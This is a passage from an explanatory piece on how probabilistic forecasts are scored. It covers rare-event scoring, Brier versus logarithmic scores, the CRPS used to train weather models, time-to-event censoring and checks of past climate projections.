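| All 100 years | 0.0475 | 0.77 |

If only crisis years count, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports f expects a score of q(1 − f)². This is lowest at f = 100 per cent, whatever q is. Keeping the quiet years but giving crises extra weight does not solve the problem. If errors in crisis years count ten times as much, the best report is

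10q ÷ (10q + 1 − q)

so a forecaster who believes 5 per cent should say 34.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in 10,000 simulated cases with a numerical outcome. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to that forecaster's number. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. For the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the good forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so the extremist looked better. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts the extreme ones too.

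Praising a pundit for predicting a crisis has the same flaw. If 1,000 commentators each picked one year out of twenty at random, about 50 would pick the year of the crisis. A fairer test is to collect all the pundit's warnings and count how many were followed by a crisis. Only five of Henry's 100 warnings were. This test groups cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, and so avoids the distortion caused by grouping them by outcome.

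Blaming forecasters when a rare event happens can be just as misleading. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) puts the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before at roughly 1 in 1,000. The earthquake alone could not show that this estimate was wrong, whatever the scientists should have told the public.

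### Two scores at a true chance of 1 per cent

Scoring every occasion with a proper score removes the incentive to overstate the chance of a rare event, but the choice of score still matters. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 per cent, and one forecaster says 0.01 per cent while another says 5 per cent.

| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
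|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 0.0100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0115 | 3.00 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The honest report of 1 per cent is best under both scores, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. The excess Brier score is the squared distance from the truth:

- for 0.01 per cent, (0.0001 − 0.01)² = 0.000098
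- for 5 per cent, (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016

The excess logarithmic score uses the formula from the proof of propriety:

- for 0.01 per cent, 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.9999) = 0.036
- for 5 per cent, 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 0.025

The Brier score depends on the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the true chance, which is 0.99 for the low forecast and 4 for the high one. The logarithmic score depends more on ratios, and the low forecast is off by a factor of 100, the high one by a factor of 5. Serafini and colleagues give a general rule that when the true chance is below one-half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance.

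Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this reason enough to abandon the score. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 25 per cent, even though it treats a fairly common event as impossible. Jewson recommends the likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes, which ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score. The likelihood favours the 25 per cent forecast only once the event has happened, not on every sample as he writes, because a forecast of zero has a perfect likelihood until then. In another of his examples, the event has a chance of 1 in 1,000, so it would not occur in about 90 per cent of samples of 100 trials.

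Luck matters just as much for the forecasts of 0.01 and 5 per cent. Over 100 independent occasions, the 5 per cent forecast gets the better Brier score only if the event happens at least three times, which has an 8 per cent probability. It gets the better logarithmic score if the event happens at least once, which has a 63 per cent probability.

### Wrong zeros and clipped forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, their average logarithmic score becomes infinite, even if 10,000 other forecasts were excellent. This penalty is logical for a forecaster who was truly certain, since no later evidence could have changed their mind, but a typing error would have the same effect.

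Organisers can avoid infinite scores by clipping, which means treating any forecast below a floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 1 per cent, a forecast of zero for an event that happens receives a penalty of 4.6. With a floor of 0.01 per cent, the penalty is 9.2. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.5 per cent and one who believes 0.001 per cent get the same score under the 1 per cent floor, so neither has a reason to work out which is right. Clipped numbers can also mislead people who use them as forecasts. If 1,000 events each have a 0.01 per cent chance, raising each forecast to 1 per cent implies that about ten will happen, when the true expectation is 0.1.

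Mistakes in resolving questions can make high floors look better than they are. Paleka and colleagues show that when some answers are recorded wrongly, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by avoiding forecasts near 0 and 100 per cent. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong at random, an event with a true chance of 0.1 per cent is recorded as a yes about 1.1 per cent of the time, so a forecast of 1.1 per cent scores best on average. An automated method that Paleka used in earlier work had an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent. At such rates, scores for rare events may depend more on recording errors than on the events.

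### A score as an average over decisions

Opinions differ on how much very small probabilities should matter. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the logarithmic score for rare events with serious effects, such as drought in the United Kingdom. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. M. J. Schervish's theorem in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) makes the choice less subjective by connecting each proper score to the decisions people base on forecasts.

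Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the theorem with an example about an umbrella. Alice would feel 2 units of regret if she carried an umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she left it at home on a wet one. She should therefore take it if the chance of rain is above her decision threshold of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40 per cent. She takes the umbrella whether the forecast is 45 or 90 per cent, so the difference between those forecasts doesn't matter to her.

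For a user with threshold t, let a false alarm cost 2t and a miss cost 2(1 − t). These costs have the right ratio for that threshold, and the 2 only sets the scale. Now imagine many users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, all acting on a forecast f. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below f has acted for nothing. If it happens, everyone with a threshold above f has failed to act. The average losses are

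no event: ∫₀ᶠ 2t dt = f²

event: ∫ᶠ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − f)²

which is the Brier score. If the thresholds instead have weights of 1 ÷ [2t(1 − t)], which are largest near 0 and 1, the same calculation gives −ln(1 − f) and −ln f, the logarithmic score. Schervish's result is that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is an average of this kind, and the scores differ only in how they weight the thresholds.

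This explains the disagreement at 1 per cent. A forecast of 0.01 per cent misleads users with thresholds between 0.01 and 1 per cent, who should act but don't. A forecast of 5 per cent misleads those with thresholds between 1 and 5 per cent, who act when they shouldn't. The second range is about four times as wide, so the low forecast does less harm if all thresholds count equally. The logarithmic score gives so much weight to the lowest thresholds that the low forecast scores worse.

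Choosing a score therefore means choosing which decisions matter. The weight on a threshold should reflect how many decisions have that threshold and how much is at stake in them. Levinstein notes that a 1 per cent chance of a house fire calls for much more insurance than a 0.01 per cent chance, but that one in a million and one in ten million are the same for practical purposes. Neither standard score fits that case well, because the Brier score puts only 1 per cent of its weight on thresholds below 1 per cent, while the logarithmic score still gives weight to differences between probabilities that would lead to the same decision.

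A good average score can also hide harm to particular users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that even when forecasts do well under one score, such as Brier, some users can still do substantially worse than they would with a constant base rate. If the forecasts are calibrated, every user will do about as well as with the base rate in the long run.

### Putting weight on low thresholds

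An organiser who cares about rare events can give more weight to low thresholds and still have a proper score. The score is a weighted sum of the losses at the chosen thresholds. Honest reporting minimises the expected loss at each threshold, so it also minimises the expected sum. The weights must depend only on the threshold, because letting them depend on whether the disaster happened creates the forecaster's dilemma. If only a few thresholds have weight, many different reports get the same score, but adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes the total strictly proper.

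Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issues thunderstorm outlooks to emergency services in three categories: "nil" (below a 9.5 per cent chance), "possible" (9.5 to 29.5 per cent) and "likely" (29.5 per cent or more). Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, score them at these two thresholds. With equal weights, their formula gives these penalties:

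| Outlook | No thunderstorm | Thunderstorm |
|---|---|---|
| Nil | 0 | 3.22 |
| Possible | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| Likely | 0.78 | 0 |

The penalty for forecasting "nil" when a storm occurs is 17 times the penalty for forecasting "possible" when none does. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a storm is 20 per cent still does best by saying "possible", which has an expected penalty of 0.43, compared with 0.64 for "nil" and 0.62 for "likely".

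By contrast, Gilbert's critical success index can encourage forecasters to announce events they consider unlikely. Loveday and colleagues show that a forecaster whose index so far is c raises the index's expected value by forecasting an event whenever its chance is at least c ÷ (1 + c). With Finley's index of 0.23, that cut-off is 19 per cent, and it would change with his index even if the damage from tornadoes and the cost of taking shelter stayed the same.

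The choice of thresholds affected whether the bureau's edits improved its score. Its meteorologists edit an automated forecast before publication, and they often capped the chance of a thunderstorm just below 30 per cent to match an outlook of "possible". Loveday and colleagues checked day-ahead forecasts for the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The edited forecasts had a better Brier score than the automated ones, but they were worse for users with thresholds between 22 and 29 per cent, and slightly worse on the score that used only the 9.5 and 29.5 per cent thresholds. If the upper threshold had been 35 per cent, the edited forecasts would have scored better whatever the two weights were.

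Weights are useful for stating which errors matter, but they do not make up for a shortage of events. In simulations where one of two competing forecasts was exactly right, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better at identifying that forecast than the ordinary logarithmic score.

### Where the outcomes can come from

Weather services get more outcomes by pooling places and dates. The 18 districts in Finley's experiment had 51 tornado periods in the season, an average of fewer than three each. Loveday and colleagues had only seven years of records to build a lightning climatology for every grid point and day of the year, so they smoothed the frequencies over neighbouring places and dates. This is reasonable because thunderstorms 40 km or a week apart form in much the same way.

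Pooling has limits even for weather. H. A. Hazen objected in 1887 that Finley's critics ignored the differences between tornado-prone districts and others, and between ordinary days and the 50 or so "special days" when tornadoes were very likely. The same storm can also affect neighbouring grid points, so Loveday and colleagues resampled whole blocks of places and days to estimate their margins of error.

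Seismologists pool in a similar way. They divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and forecast whether an earthquake in each magnitude range will occur in each cell within, say, five years. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and declaring no preference if the interval includes zero. They also found that a score used in international earthquake-forecasting experiments is generally improper. Under this score, forecasters in effect bet against one another, and the bias depends on who else takes part.

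Many political and technological events have no comparable cases to pool. If the question is whether any country will use a nuclear weapon in war this year, each year gives one outcome. If the annual chance were 3 per cent, a century without such use would still have a probability of about 5 per cent. We can also learn little about the chance today from conditions a century ago, before the weapons existed.

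A forecaster can answer a group of related questions, such as whether there will be a coup in each of 200 countries. If the forecaster gives each coup a 1 per cent chance, about two should happen. Seven or more would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, because the chance of that would be less than 1 per cent if the forecasts were right and the coups were independent. No coups would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, because that has a 13 per cent chance. Seven coups would be weaker evidence if one coup makes others more likely.

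When an event is too rare to score, forecasts of the steps leading to it can sometimes be scored instead. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance of a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers this year, a 10 per cent chance that it leads to direct fighting, and a 5 per cent chance that the fighting leads to nuclear use. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear use by this route. Over several years and pairs of countries, there will be some outcomes to score for confrontations, but few for fighting and perhaps none for nuclear use. If the last figure should have been 25 per cent, the final forecast is five times too low, and nobody could detect the error from the forecaster's good record on confrontations.

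Other people can also examine the forecaster's stated reasoning. They may notice that the chain leaves out an accidental launch, or that the 5 per cent comes from a poor choice of past cases. But a forecaster can still give a convincing explanation for a poor probability estimate.

### Does skill on common events carry over?

People often rely on a forecaster's record on ordinary questions because they have no other evidence. There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who regularly ignores base rates or overreacts to news when forecasting elections will probably do the same when forecasting nuclear war. A good record over many ordinary questions is also less likely to be luck than one correct prediction of a crisis.

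Ordinary forecasting questions hardly test the probabilities that matter for rare events. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except a set of events with a true chance of 1 per cent, to which one gives 1 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent. Their expected Brier scores on those events differ by only 0.00008, which is too little for any tournament to detect reliably. Yet the fair price of insurance against such an event would be ten times higher under the first forecast than under the second. The expected difference in logarithmic score is larger, at 0.014 per question, but it shows up only if the tournament includes enough of these events for some to happen.

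In *ForecastBench-Sim*'s simulated city, most AI models did reasonably well on mid-range questions, but all of them overestimated rare events. A forecaster's good record on common questions is therefore a reason to take them seriously when they say a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance rather than a 20 per cent chance, but it is little help in judging whether the chance is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

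## Which scores suit amounts, dates and weather maps?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that tomorrow's high in Albany will exceed 30 °C. The Brier score is 0.81 whether the high turns out to be 29.9 °C or 20 °C. Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no question discards how far the high fell below 30 °C. It can also hide differences between forecasters, since one who expects 32 °C and one who expects 38 °C might both say 90 per cent.

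Asking about 25, 28 and 33 °C as well would recover some of what was lost. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses every possible threshold.

### Adding up Brier scores over all thresholds

For a temperature forecast, the CRPS is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − o(z))² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and o(z) is 1 if it was z or lower and 0 if it was not. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the threshold z. Suppose three runs of an ensemble give 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the thermometer reads 21 °C.

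| Thresholds | Forecast chance of being at or below | Outcome | Brier score | Brier score × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 °C | 1/3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20 to 21 °C | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 21 to 22 °C | 2/3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

All three runs are on the correct side of every other threshold, so the CRPS is 0.78 °C. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 30.1 °C scores 0.2 °C when the high is 29.9 °C and 10.1 °C when it is 20 °C. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score at each threshold by reporting the probability they believe, so they get their best expected CRPS by reporting the distribution they believe.

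For an ensemble of M runs, the same score can be calculated without the integral:

CRPS = average distance from the runs to the outcome − S ÷ (2M²)

S is the sum of the distances between runs, with each pair counted twice. In the example, the average distance to the outcome is (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67, and S is 2 × (2 + 4 + 2) = 16. The score is 1.67 − 16 ÷ 18 = 0.78, as before. The "fair" version divides S by 2M(M − 1) instead, which gives 1.67 − 16 ÷ 12 = 0.33.

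The fair version corrects for the number of runs. Suppose the runs and the real temperature are independent draws from the same distribution, so only adding runs could improve the ensemble, and let D be the average difference between two draws. The expected standard score for M runs is then D(M + 1) ÷ (2M), or 0.67D for three runs and 0.51D for 51. The expected fair score is 0.5D for any number of runs, so the fair version suits comparisons of forecasting systems with ensembles of different sizes. If people will act on those three runs exactly as they stand, the standard version is the right one.

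A user who cares mainly about some amounts can weight the thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each Brier score by a weight w(z) before adding them up. If only thresholds above 20 °C matter, the first row of the table is left out and the score is 0.56. The ordinary formula gives the same result if every value below 20 is replaced with 20, so that the runs become 20, 20 and 22. Because the weights depend only on the threshold, this score avoids the forecaster's dilemma of scoring only the hot days.

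### Why developers train weather models on the CRPS

The first learned weather models minimised the squared error of a single forecast, which made their forecasts too smooth. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation of the reason. Measure a quantity as its departure from normal, in units of its standard deviation. If the forecast has standard deviation s and a correlation of r with the outcome, the expected squared error is

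s² + 1 − 2sr

which is lowest when s = r. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an expected error of 0.80, while one that varies only 60 per cent as much has 0.64. The less predictable a feature is, the more a model gains by flattening it. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, made winter storm Eunice too weak and too smooth three and a half days before it struck in February 2022.

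Subich and colleagues changed the training loss so that it no longer favours overly smooth forecasts. After further training with this loss, GraphCast could realistically represent details as small as 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before.

Training on the CRPS solves the problem differently, because differences between runs can represent the uncertainty while each run keeps its sharp features. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of ECMWF's learned model, AIFS. The version trained on squared error lost small-scale detail over ten days, while the runs of the version trained on the CRPS did not visibly blur.

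Two runs per training example are enough to train a model on the fair CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's FGN model this way in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, and Cheon did the same with a much smaller ensemble. With two runs, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer run. If a model's runs are too alike, the outcome often falls outside both. If they vary too much, both often land far from the outcome on the same side. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble, on 99.9 per cent of the combinations of variable, height and forecast range, with an average improvement of 6.5 per cent.

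The fair version gives a perfect score of 0 whenever all runs but one match the outcome exactly, however far off the last run is, and this matters in training. If the outcome is 21 °C, for example, runs of 21, 21 and 45 score 0, and so do runs of 21, 21 and 450. Exact ties like this are more likely when developers use low-precision arithmetic to save computing time. Lang and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent standard CRPS, which gives the first set of runs a score of 0.13 and increases as the stray run moves further from the outcome.

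### Categories, quantiles and curves

The ranked probability score handles forecasts that use ordered categories. Like the CRPS, it adds up Brier scores, in this case at the boundaries between categories. Suppose two seasonal outlooks give the following chances, and the season turns out wet.

| Outlook | Dry | Normal | Wet | Ranked probability score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
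| Leaning normal | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Leaning dry | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85 | 1.20 |

A forecaster may instead state a quantile, such as a river level that the flood peak has a 90 per cent chance of staying at or below. The pinball loss scores a quantile x for the probability α:

- α × (outcome − x) if the outcome is above x
- (1 − α) × (x − outcome) if it is at or below x

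If the forecaster's 90 per cent quantile is 5 metres, the pinball loss is 0.9 for a peak of 6 metres and 0.1 for a peak of 4 metres. Raising the quantile by a centimetre reduces the loss by 0.9 centimetres when the peak is higher and increases it by 0.1 centimetres when the peak is lower. On average, these changes cancel out when the peak has a 90 per cent chance of being lower, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true quantile. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, note that integrating the pinball loss over all values of α and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

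At α = 50 per cent, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error rewards people for reporting their median. Squared error rewards them for reporting their mean. An organiser who asks for a "best estimate" should say whether they want the median or the mean. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated forecasters who predicted when products would fail. When everyone reported a mean and was scored by absolute error, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too early beat one who had the same information and correct probabilities. The forecaster with correct probabilities won when everyone reported a median instead.

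Event platforms such as Metaculus can ask for a probability curve over an amount or a date, and score it by the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. The height is a probability per unit, so a flat curve from 15 to 25 °C has a height of 0.1 per degree. It scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for any outcome in that range and infinity for any outcome outside it. Converting to Fahrenheit would divide every height by 1.8 and add 0.59 to everyone's score, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

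An ensemble is a list of numbers, so it has to be smoothed into a probability curve before the logarithmic score can be computed. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. If the runs are again 18, 20 and 22 °C but the outcome is 27 °C, replacing each run with a bell curve gives a score of 14.5 when the curves have a standard deviation of 1 °C and 5.8 when they have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The CRPS is 6.1 °C and can be computed without smoothing.

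### Do near misses deserve credit?

Both seasonal outlooks gave a wet season a 30 per cent chance, so their logarithmic scores are the same. The ranked probability score is better for the outlook that put most of the remaining probability on "normal", the category next to "wet". That seems fair to a water manager, who would have been worse off preparing for a drought.

Du argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. For continuous quantities, the logarithmic score is essentially the only smooth proper score with this property. It is also easy to interpret, since a gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) between two forecasters' scores means that one gave what happened twice the probability the other did.

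Du's main objection is that the CRPS does not reliably reward near misses anyway. Du compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape in different positions. These could be temperature forecasts. Forecast A gives even chances to 9–11 °C and 19–21 °C, perhaps because nobody knows whether a cold front will arrive in time. Forecast B gives even chances to 14–16 °C and 24–26 °C. The temperature turns out to be 15 °C. B gave a 50 per cent chance to 14–16 °C and A gave that range no chance, yet A has the better CRPS, 2.33 against 2.58. For any one forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome is at the median, even if the forecast gives that value no chance.

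The CRPS can also rank two forecasts differently when the scale changes. In another of Du's examples, for speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, its ranking of two wind forecasts reversed when they were converted from wind speed to wind power, which depends on the cube of speed. Differences in logarithmic score stay the same after any such conversion.

The CRPS is still proper in these examples, so if B's probabilities are correct, B will have the better average CRPS over many days. The result for 15 °C also makes sense for people who act when the temperature passes some threshold. Forecast A gave uncertain or wrong probabilities for thresholds between 9 and 21 °C, and B did so for thresholds between 14 and 26 °C, so the two were about equally unhelpful to these users. A trader with a contract that pays only if the high is between 14 and 16 °C would have found B far more useful. The CRPS suits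 decisions that depend on a threshold, while the logarithmic score suits decisions like the trader's that depend on a narrow range. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, which still allows reporting the CRPS as well.

There is also a practical argument for giving some credit for closeness. A forecaster who spreads all the probability between 18.0 and 20.9 °C gets an infinite logarithmic score whether the thermometer reads 21.0 or 40 °C, though few users would regard the forecast as equally bad in both cases.

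### A storm in the wrong place

Scoring a weather map square by square can penalize a misplaced storm twice. Suppose a thunderstorm covers 4 squares of a grid, and a forecast gets its size and strength right but puts it over 4 neighbouring squares. The forecast has 8 errors, 4 where it missed the storm and 4 where it gave a false alarm. A forecast of no storm has only 4 errors. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) notes that it makes forecasting nothing preferable to forecasting an event slightly out of place. At first, the double penalty was mostly a nuisance for people who compared high-resolution models with coarse ones. Once developers began to train models on squared error, it became another cause of blurred storms in the models' forecasts.

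One remedy is to check whether a storm occurred nearby. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) draws a square about 33 km wide around each grid point and counts a hit if both the forecast and the radar show a storm somewhere inside it. A storm misplaced by 10 km then counts as a hit at most points around it. However, the check no longer distinguishes a forecast that is right to the kilometre from one that is 10 km out, so the size of the square should reflect how precisely users need to know the location.

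Such checks usually produce a critical success index, which can encourage forecasters to announce unlikely events. Pic and colleagues describe a method that keeps the score proper by converting the forecast and the observations in the same way, for example into total rainfall over a river basin or the strongest wind in a district, and then applying a proper score to the result.

### What separate scores miss

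A forecast can give perfect probabilities for every square and still be a poor forecast of the whole map. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50 per cent chance of 10 mm of rain and otherwise stay dry. In one forecast the rain falls on both towns or neither, and in the other the rain in each town is independent. An emergency service that can handle a flood in only one town would plan for a 50 per cent chance of being overwhelmed under the first forecast and 25 per cent under the second. If 10 mm falls in both towns, the scores are as follows.

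| | Both or neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS for each town | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Energy score | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Variogram score for the pair | 0 | 25 |

The energy score has the same form as the CRPS but treats each run as a single point with one coordinate per place:

energy score = average distance from the runs to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two runs

The variogram score compares the predicted and actual differences between places. The forecast that treats the towns as unrelated implies an average rainfall difference of 5 mm, but the actual difference was 0, so the score is (5 − 0)² = 25.

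Both scores have weaknesses. Pic and colleagues report that the energy score is more sensitive to errors in the average than in how places are related, and that it distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of places grows. The variogram score can't detect an error that is the same everywhere, so adding 100 mm to the forecast for every town would leave it unchanged. Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores, each for a known purpose.

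Alet and colleagues checked FGN by calculating the CRPS for averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7 per cent on the averages and 7.5 per cent on the maximums, even though its training scored each place separately and never rewarded it for getting the relations between places right. Alet and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not a guarantee, that this is due to the network's design. All the randomness in a forecast step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole map of 87 million values, so a change in one place tends to come with matching changes elsewhere. Separate models for each town, trained on the same score, would not learn how likely the towns are to flood together.

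The same problem arises across days. Seven daily forecasts can each be calibrated and still together give the wrong chance of a week-long heatwave. Dodson and Dutta (2025) point out in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* that the usual weather scores judge one moment at a time. They propose a strictly proper score that compares whole paths of the weather over several days.

Event questions can be linked in the same way as the two towns. Suppose Irene and Jack both give a 50 per cent chance to a ceasefire by 31 March and the same chance to a port reopening by 30 June. Irene thinks the port will reopen if and only if there is a ceasefire, while Jack thinks the two are unrelated. Irene therefore puts the chance of both happening at 50 per cent and Jack puts it at 25 per cent, but their scores on the two questions will be identical whatever happens.

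Separate scores also can't reveal that a forecaster's beliefs contradict each other. A forecaster might give each of two events a 60 per cent chance but believe there is only a 10 per cent chance of both. That is impossible, because the two chances add up to 120 per cent and so must overlap by at least 20. Nobody will notice unless the organiser asks about the combination. With two questions, the organiser can solve the problem by asking for the probabilities of all four combinations, which must add up to 100 per cent. If both events happen, Irene's logarithmic score is 0.69 and Jack's is 1.39. Ten linked questions would have 1,024 combinations, so the organiser would have to choose the few that matter.

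### When will it happen?

A question such as "Will a person walk on Mars by 2030?" can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is yes. If a platform scores only the questions of this kind that have resolved so far, a forecaster who said 100 per cent to everything will have a perfect record until the deadlines pass.

Questions about dates generally have this problem. At any time, we know the dates of the events that have already happened. For the rest, we know only that the date is still to come. Statisticians call these cases censored, and a scorer may be tempted to leave them out.

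Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after about six months on average. Two forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know everything about each product except how long its last stage will take. Hannah correctly believes that this stage lasts a month on average, and Penny thinks it lasts half a month.

| CRPS in months (lower is better) | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|
| All products, once every one has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
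| Only the 21% that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| All products, counting only the first 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 |

Penny comes first in the middle row because products that fail early tend to have a short last stage. Products with a long last stage are still working, so they aren't counted yet.

The last row uses the 2026 remedy, a threshold-weighted CRPS. It covers every case, whether or not the event has happened, and adds up the Brier scores only for dates up to a fixed horizon. To compute it, one replaces every later date in the forecasts and outcomes with the horizon. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a ceasefire on day 20, day 60 and day 200, and the horizon is 90 days. The dates become 20, 60 and 90. If the governments sign on day 40, the score is 14.4 days. If they haven't signed by day 90, the outcome becomes 90 and the score is 17.8 days. Changing day 200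 to day 2,000 would make no difference, because nothing that happens within 90 days can show which forecast is better.

A logarithmic version also works, using the height of the forecast curve if the event happens before the horizon and the total probability given to later dates if it does not. An older fix, the survival-CRPS, is not proper, and at a two-month horizon it again ranked Penny ahead of Hannah. It scores products that fail before the horizon against the whole forecast, including dates after the horizon, but scores the other products only up to the horizon. If a predicted date is already past the horizon, moving it later can therefore worsen a forecaster's score but never improve it.

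The choice of horizon can change how imperfect forecasters rank. Another forecaster, Omar, has the same information as Hannah but expects the last stage to take three months, while Muli has less information and uses it correctly. Omar scores better than Muli over six months (0.380 against 0.440) but worse over twelve (0.943 against 0.920). The horizon should therefore match the period in which people will use the forecasts, and the organiser should fix it before seeing the scores.

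Forecasts of a median date or another quantile can also be scored up to a horizon, using a pinball loss that replaces later dates in the same way. Taggart and colleagues prove that this is impossible for an expected date. Suppose one forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60 per cent chance of coming on day 10 and a 40 per cent chance of coming on day 100, and another gives the same chances for days 10 and 120. Their expected dates are day 46 and day 54. Both dates fall before the 90-day horizon, but the forecasters agree about everything that could happen by then, so no score based on those 90 days can reward each of them for reporting their own expected date. Both forecasts have a median of day 10. A question about timing should therefore ask for a median or a range.

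Taggart and colleagues also applied the method to two flood-forecasting systems at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, using 665 forecast times at eight places in one river catchment. In more than 81 per cent of cases, the water did not reach the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period. Scoring only the floods would have discarded most of the record and favoured whichever system tended to predict them too soon. With every case included, one system had an average score of 3.3 hours and the other 3.7, a statistically significant difference.

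The remedy requires the same horizon for every case, which a flood service has automatically but an event platform does not. A platform could score each question over its first 90 days and include every question that opened at least 90 days ago, whether or not it has resolved. The platform would have to wait three months to score a new question, but it would no longer count early yes answers while leaving out questions that are still open.

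## How can conditional and very distant forecasts be judged?

In 1975 the geochemist Wallace Broecker published a projection of global warming. He expected the air to contain 424 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2016, but the measured figure was 404, according to Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming*. Even a perfect climate model would project too much warming if it were given too much carbon dioxide. When emissions differ from those assumed in a projection, an error in the projected temperature therefore does not show that the model was wrong. Testing the model requires calculating how much warming it implies for the gases that people actually emitted.

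### Correcting for the emissions that occurred

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with five temperature records. Fourteen of the projections came from a search for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and one came from each of the first three IPCC reports. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

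They made the comparison twice, first with the temperatures as they stood and then with an allowance for forcing. Forcing is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The second comparison used

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from a forcing increase of 2 watts, but forcing rose by only 1.5 watts and the world warmed by 0.75 °C. The projection was a third too high, yet the implied response is 1.85 °C for both the model and the real world.

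| Comparison | Consistent | Too warm | Too cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming relative to forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The correction can also expose errors. Five projections failed the first comparison and passed the second, but J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection did the opposite. It had matched the observed temperatures because he assumed too little forcing and too sensitive a climate, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

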